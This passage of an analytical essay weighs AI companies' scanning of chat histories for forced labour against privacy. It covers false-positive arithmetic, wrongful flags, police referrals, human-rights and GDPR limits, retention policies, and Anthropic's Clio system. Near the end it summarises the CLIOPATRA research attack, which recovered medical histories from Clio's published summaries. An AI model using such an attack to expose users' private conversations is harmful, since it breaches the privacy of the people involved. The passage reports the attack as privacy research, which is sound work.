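In September 2026, OpenAI put its number of users at 1.2 billion. Everything else in the following calculation is illustrative. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is involved in running a forced labour scheme, and that a detector which reads whole accounts has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With p for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate,

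share of flags that are correct = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f).

The detector flags 9,600 of the 12,000 users involved in schemes. It also flags about 1.2 million innocent users, so under 1% of its flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0008%, or one innocent user in 125,000. None of the monitoring experiments described earlier came anywhere near that rate.

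A second stage of review can help a great deal, depending on what the reviewer knows. The third and last rows of the table both assume that reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags. In the third row, reviewers have outside information, such as a company register or a hotline report, and wrongly confirm 2% of the flags on innocent users. In the last row, they have only the records that misled the detector, and wrongly confirm 20%.

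| Stage | Users involved in schemes | Innocent users | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 12,000 | about 1.2 billion | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 9,600 | about 1.2 million | 0.8% |
| Confirmed with outside information | 8,640 | about 24,000 | 26% |
| Confirmed from the same records | 8,640 | about 240,000 | 3.5% |

Even with outside information, nearly three in four confirmed users would be innocent. Review would spare most innocent users a ban, but reviewers would first have to read all 1.2 million of their files. At fifteen minutes per file, strangers would spend about 300,000 hours reading private conversations, or a year's work for nearly 190 people. The second stage therefore reduces wrongful punishment much more than intrusion.

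A better detector reduces both. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse flagged 48% fewer images in early tests while finding the same number of abusive ones. The same improvement in detecting forced labour would raise the share of correct flags from 0.8% to about 1.5%. It may be harder to achieve, because an abusive image is itself evidence of abuse, while a ledger often doesn't show that the labour is forced.

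### Who would be flagged by mistake

Among the 1.2 billion people, the mistakes would disproportionately affect those in the table, because their activity would routinely resemble a labour scheme, while that of a student who only asks for help with physics rarely would.

| User | Innocent activity that resembles a sign | What a mistake could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Migrant worker | Asks about a recruitment debt, an expired visa or a passport the employer is holding | The translator they rely on, and perhaps contact with immigration police |
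| Lawful recruiter | Repeats advertisements, arranges visas and recovers travel costs from wages | Delayed placements, and bans elsewhere if companies share the flag |
| Caseworker | Pastes in contracts, ledgers and statements from many victims | Clients' confidentiality |
| Researcher | Collects scam scripts and traffickers' advertisements | Access to the material halfway through a project |
| Survivor | Describes captivity and asks about crimes committed under orders | Trust in the service, and perhaps a police inquiry |

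A detector that adds up signs of forced labour without accounting for why they are there might give its highest score to a charity caseworker, above the captors she is trying to stop. A captor's account contains the records of one site, while a caseworker who helps forty people may have pasted in records from a dozen.

There is some evidence of mistakes with employment text. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) examined what Anthropic's safety classifiers were flagging on Claude, its chat assistant, and found that they often wrongly flagged conversations about improving a CV or applying for a job. The researchers suspect that the personal details in these documents made them look like attempts to track somebody. The classifiers have probably changed since 2024, but a migrant applying for work abroad would have produced the kind of text they wrongly flagged.

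Lawyers have a particular reason to worry about monitoring. Public defender Stephen Hardwick, quoted in Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, points out that criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes and need confidentiality to do so. Al-Sibai also asks how OpenAI prevents people from impersonating somebody else to send the police to that person's door. A recruiter could do this to a competitor by opening an account in the competitor's name and asking for a debt ledger and a curfew notice.

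### Bans and referrals when the user is a captive

A correct flag can also do harm if the person typing is a victim, as some scam workers are. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) says the company aims to revoke access immediately when it finds an offence that merits a ban, and that it may ban the same user's other accounts. That policy concerns violence, but if OpenAI applied it to a scam compound, a captive could lose both the account his supervisor makes him use and a private one where he had been asking how to get home, while the supervisor could open a new account the same day.

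A police referral carries more risk. Officers who receive a captive's messages will find hundreds of fraud attempts that he wrote. They may charge him, or deport him to a country where he still owes the recruiter money. In some places the compound's owners may have paid the local police.

The non-punishment principle, which the OSCE urges governments to adopt, exists for such cases. The European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning in *V.C.L. and A.N. v. the United Kingdom* (2021), which concerned two Vietnamese teenagers whom British police had found working on cannabis farms. Prosecutors went ahead despite signs that the teenagers had been trafficked, and the Court held that the United Kingdom had violated the ban on slavery and forced labour. It required the authorities to have a qualified person assess whether a suspect had been trafficked before deciding whether to prosecute,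 and to have clear reasons if they then disagreed with the assessment. It didn't grant victims general immunity.

An AI company's referral may determine how the police first see the user. The company could state that the user may be acting under coercion, include any messages about quotas, beatings or escape, and send the file to a specialist anti-trafficking unit instead of the nearest police station. It should also keep those messages after a ban, because they may be the captive's best defence. Sega's *Разговорите с ChatGPT може да стигнат до съда* reports that a Washington Post review found chat logs cited in 12 public court cases over two years. In another case, a federal judge in New York refused to give a defendant's chats with Claude the privilege that covers talks with a lawyer.

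### A dispute over telling the police

The best-documented dispute over police referral concerns a mass shooting in Canada. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of an 18-year-old from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it but didn't tell the police. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's minister for AI that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral (O’Leary, 2026). After the attack, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had also used a second account.

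Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* relays a Wall Street Journal report on a dispute inside OpenAI over reporting users to the police. Staff who investigated dangerous users wanted to notify the police far more often than the 15 to 30 times a year then usual, while the legal team wanted more privacy for users. The company argued that over-enforcement also does harm, for example when police turn up unannounced at a young person's home.

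British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, the province claims that one phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting, and says that OpenAI has refused to show it the conversations. Without them, outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was. The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026) reports that lawyers for the victims' families allege OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". The arithmetic above suggests why a company might fear this.

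OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred, and that the company would refer the banned account if it were discovered today. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) quotes the company's claim of more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, at least 26 times the old figure. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so we don't know how many of these users were dangerous. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, which might include a breakdown.

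A case in Florida has prompted the opposite worry. After Claude's safety system flagged a user's messages about shooting at a sheriff's office, an Anthropic employee judged the threat real and sent the messages to the police. Kommersant's *Нейросеть настучала шерифу* reports that the user, a 30-year-old woman, now faces a felony charge and says she was using the chatbot as a diary. She had also written that she had just got a new gun, so the referral is easy to defend, but Kommersant notes that users still can't tell which chats will be referred to the police.

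Companies are likely to keep reporting more users, because a failure to report somebody who then kills ends up in court and in the newspapers, while few people hear about it when police question an innocent payroll clerk. But a test of imminent violence works badly for forced labour, because a debt ledger records harm that has gone on for months and rarely mentions a planned attack. OpenAI did share information about the Poipet network with authorities, so it must apply some other test to organised crime.

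### An absolute ban and a qualified right

Human rights treaties protect people from slavery more strictly than they protect privacy. Article 8 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN treaty of 1966, bans slavery, servitude and forced labour, as does Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR). Under both treaties, the ban on slavery and servitude is absolute, and a state can't suspend it even in wartime. The ban on forced labour is slightly weaker, because both treaties make exceptions, such as for military service, and let a state suspend this part of the ban in a public emergency. If an employer confines a worker indefinitely over a debt, the worker may well be in servitude and so have the stronger protection.

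Privacy is a qualified right. Article 17 of the ICCPR forbids only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with it. Article 8 of the ECHR permits interference that has a basis in law, serves a listed aim such as preventing crime or protecting the rights of others, and is necessary in a democratic society.

Supporters of broad monitoring have a serious argument. States may never trade away people's freedom from slavery, but they may limit privacy to protect people from it. The harms also differ in scale, since a captive may lose years of her life, while most monitored users would never learn that a machine had read their chats. In *Rantsev v. Cyprus and Russia* (2010), which concerned a young Russian woman who died in Cyprus after working in a cabaret, the European Court of Human Rights also held that states must take practical steps to protect people from trafficking as well as pass laws against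 it.

Opponents can answer that an absolute ban limits what may be done to a person but doesn't permit every method of preventing the abuse. The ban on torture is absolute too, and nobody concludes that governments may put cameras in every home to detect it. The duty in *Rantsev* also arises only when the authorities know, or ought to know, of circumstances that create a credible suspicion that a particular person is being trafficked or is in immediate danger of it, and it must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. A search of 1.2 billion accounts starts without any such suspicion. Many of the innocent people it would flag are migrants and survivors, whom the ban on slavery is meant to protect.

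The treaties bind states, so an AI company can't violate them directly, but states must protect people's privacy from companies. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's personal messages on a work account, and the European Court of Human Rights held that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. It told national courts to consider whether the employer had given notice, how far the monitoring went, what justified it, whether less intrusive means were available, what the consequences were and what safeguards existed. These questions apply well to an AI company that reads its users' histories.

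Broad monitoring is hard to call necessary when nobody has shown that it works, and no company has published a detection rate for forced labour. Less intrusive means are also available, such as searching only the accounts connected to a lead from another company. If a lead narrowed the search to 1,000 accounts, 50 of them involved in a scheme, the same detector would flag 40 of the 50 and about one of the 950 innocent users. Innocent users connected to such a lead may well resemble those involved, which would raise the false-positive rate. But even at a rate of 5%, about 46% of the flags would be correct, compared with under 1% in the general search.

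Proportionality then requires weighing the gain against the intrusion. A targeted search examines 1,000 people to find 40, while the general search examines 1.2 billion to find 9,600. Supporters of the general search can fairly point out that it finds far more, including some schemes that would never produce a lead. On present evidence, though, the ban on slavery justifies following up leads thoroughly but not reading everyone's history. A company would have a much stronger case for a wider search if it measured how often it wrongly flagged honest employers of migrants and found very few errors.

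### The GDPR on profiling

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies directly. It defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour or economic situation, which would plainly include scoring users for suspected labour abuse. The company needs a legal basis for the scoring, most likely its legitimate interest in preventing crime on its service, and must show that the processing is necessary and that users' interests don't outweigh its own. It must also limit the data to what the purpose requires and, because the processing is risky, will generally have to write an impact assessment beforehand.

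Some data have extra protection, including data on health, ethnic origin, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Debts and immigration status aren't on the list, although a detector for forced labour would look for them first. But the European Court of Justice held in 2022 that the stricter rules also cover data that reveal a protected fact indirectly, as a partner's name may reveal a person's sexual orientation. The court's reasoning resembles the mosaic argument, and here it limits companies. A profile assembled from clinic letters and requests for sick leave would come under the rules on health data even if the word "illness" never appeared.

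Article 22 generally gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a chat account may not be significant enough for a casual user, but could be for a recruitment agency that runs its office on one. Companies usually answer that a person makes the final decision, but the European Court of Justice weakened that defence in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. It held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision because lenders "draw strongly" on it. Under that reasoning, human review would give the user little protection if reviewers had a few minutes per file and confirmed nearly every flag.

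### Short retention

The simplest way to reduce the loss of privacy is to delete conversations sooner. The table gives the retention periods in the companies' policies as of late 2025, but the companies revise these policies often.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for consumers | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it |
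| OpenAI's interface for developers | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs, by default | Longer if the law requires it |
| Claude for consumers | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training on them | Up to two years for the text and seven for the classifier's scores |
| Google's Gemini interface for developers | 55 days for abuse monitoring | The same period |

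A user who never deletes anything can build up several years of history. Under Anthropic's policy, the score from a mistaken flag could outlast the conversation that caused it by five years, and once the conversation was gone, nobody could check whether the score had been fair.

Courts can override a deletion policy. In May 2025, a judge hearing the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, an obligation that lasted until late September. Regulators have pushed in the other direction. MLT Aikins' *Canadian privacy regulators release landmark joint investigation findings on OpenAI’s ChatGPT* reports that Canadian authorities found deficiencies in retention, access rights and accountability. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called OpenAI's collection of data "overly broad". Both findings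 concern the initial training of OpenAI's models, not its search for abuse, but regulators could apply the same standards to a monitoring archive.

Deleting text quickly protects innocent users' privacy, but it also removes evidence that account monitoring needs. If the five documents in the earlier worked example arrived one a month, a system that kept text for only 30 days would never hold them all at once. At best it would have the payroll alone, which was far weaker evidence than the full set. A company could delete the payroll and keep a short note, such as "worker debts grew in June". The note would contain fewer private details, but an employer would find it harder to challenge, because the payroll would no longer be available to show that the model had misread it.

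### Several signs before anyone reads

Another way to limit intrusion is to keep every file closed to human readers until it contains several different signs. Suppose a detector looks for five signs, that each appears in 60% of schemes' accounts and 2% of innocent ones, and that the signs are independent. These figures are invented too. The chance that an account shows at least three of the five is

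P(3 or more) = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵,

where q is the chance of each sign. That gives 68% for schemes and 0.008% for innocent users. The last row of the table adds a complication. It assumes that 1.2 million of the innocent users are honest employers who house migrant workers, and that each sign appears in half of their accounts.

| Rule | Users involved in schemes | Innocent users | Share correct |
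|---|---|---|---|
| Open the file after any one sign | about 11,900 | about 115 million | 0.01% |
| Open it after three signs | about 8,200 | about 93,000 | 8% |
| The same, with honest employers of migrants | about 8,200 | about 693,000 | 1.2% |

Waiting for three signs spares well over 100 million people a mistaken flag but misses about 3,700 more of those involved in schemes. But in the last row, employers of migrants receive 87% of the mistaken flags, though they make up only 0.1% of users. The company could reduce this concentration by requiring at least one sign that can't be explained by housing workers on site, such as debts that keep growing while people work full time.

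Appeals can correct some of the remaining errors. OpenAI lets people appeal enforcement decisions and says it reviews those appeals. An honest recruiter could support an appeal with a licence and a few contracts. A captive could hardly write a frank appeal with a supervisor watching, and a captor can pay somebody to write a convincing one. An appeal also can't undo a police visit or the loss of privacy once a reviewer has read the user's material. If companies published how many bans they reversed, outsiders would have a minimum figure for mistakes, since some people who lose an account unfairly will never appeal.

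Milder penalties would reduce the harm from each mistake. When a user tries to generate sexual images of children, OpenAI now shows a warning and suspends the account for 24 hours, and it permanently bans repeat offenders. Such a suspension would only inconvenience an honest agency, but like Azure's notices, it could alert a captor.

### Clio

Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin and colleagues describe the process:

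1. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. The system groups similar summaries together, and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
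5. Analysts explore what is left on a map of topics.

The researchers tested the privacy of this process on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. They tested its accuracy on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and Clio put 94% in the right category.

Clio has also detected abuse that no single conversation revealed. It found a large group of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on one topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and banned them. This is evidence that a provider can detect coordinated misuse from ordinary commercial text. But the network was large and repetitive, unlike a labour scheme with three accounts.

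Such a scheme would disappear at the second step because a group of three accounts is too small to keep. For safety work, Anthropic therefore switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and allows results to be traced to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff can see these results, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone. These precautions are sensible, but the privacy test results don't apply to a version without half of the privacy layers.

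The researchers acknowledge other limits that matter for forced labour. Clio can't determine what a user intends, isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, and can miss a plan spread over several companies' models. It costs an estimated $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so processing one conversation from each of 1.2 billion users would cost about $586,000. The Court in *Carpenter* was worried about records that investigators can compile without effort, and the cost of reading conversations is now too low to protect anybody's privacy.

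Outside researchers have since challenged the research version. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio containing invented medical conversations. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted conversations, and was almost never wrong when claiming success. The average number of exposed conversations fell as the total number of conversations grew. One of the three researchers works at Google, which competes with Anthropic, but they say they chose Clio because it was documented well enough to test.

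Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was in practice and described safeguards it was exploring. In August 2026 it opened the system to some outside researchers and reported that an independent audit had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't cover an attacker who plants conversations and then reads the published summaries. The two results are compatible because they concern different attackers. The danger to a captive would be that a supervisor could learn from a published summary that somebody at the site had asked about escape.

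Annamalai and colleagues would prefer a formal guarantee to layers of instructions. The best-known one is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change what a system publishes. Let M be the system, D and D′ two collections of conversations that differ only in one person's data, and S any set of possible outputs. Then

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S),

where a smaller ε gives stronger protection. Tamkin and colleagues considered this hard to apply to written descriptions, though other researchers have built a system that does so.

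The guarantee also limits detection. If ε is 1, nothing the system publishes can have a likelihood ratio above e, about 2.7, as evidence about any one user. If the odds that a user is involved in a scheme start at 1 to 100,000, that evidence can raise the probability to no more than 0.003%. For three accounts together, the limit is e³, about 20, which is roughly the likelihood ratio of the payroll alone in the worked example. Anthropic could use such a system to learn that many people ask about recruitment debts, but not to find one captor's account.
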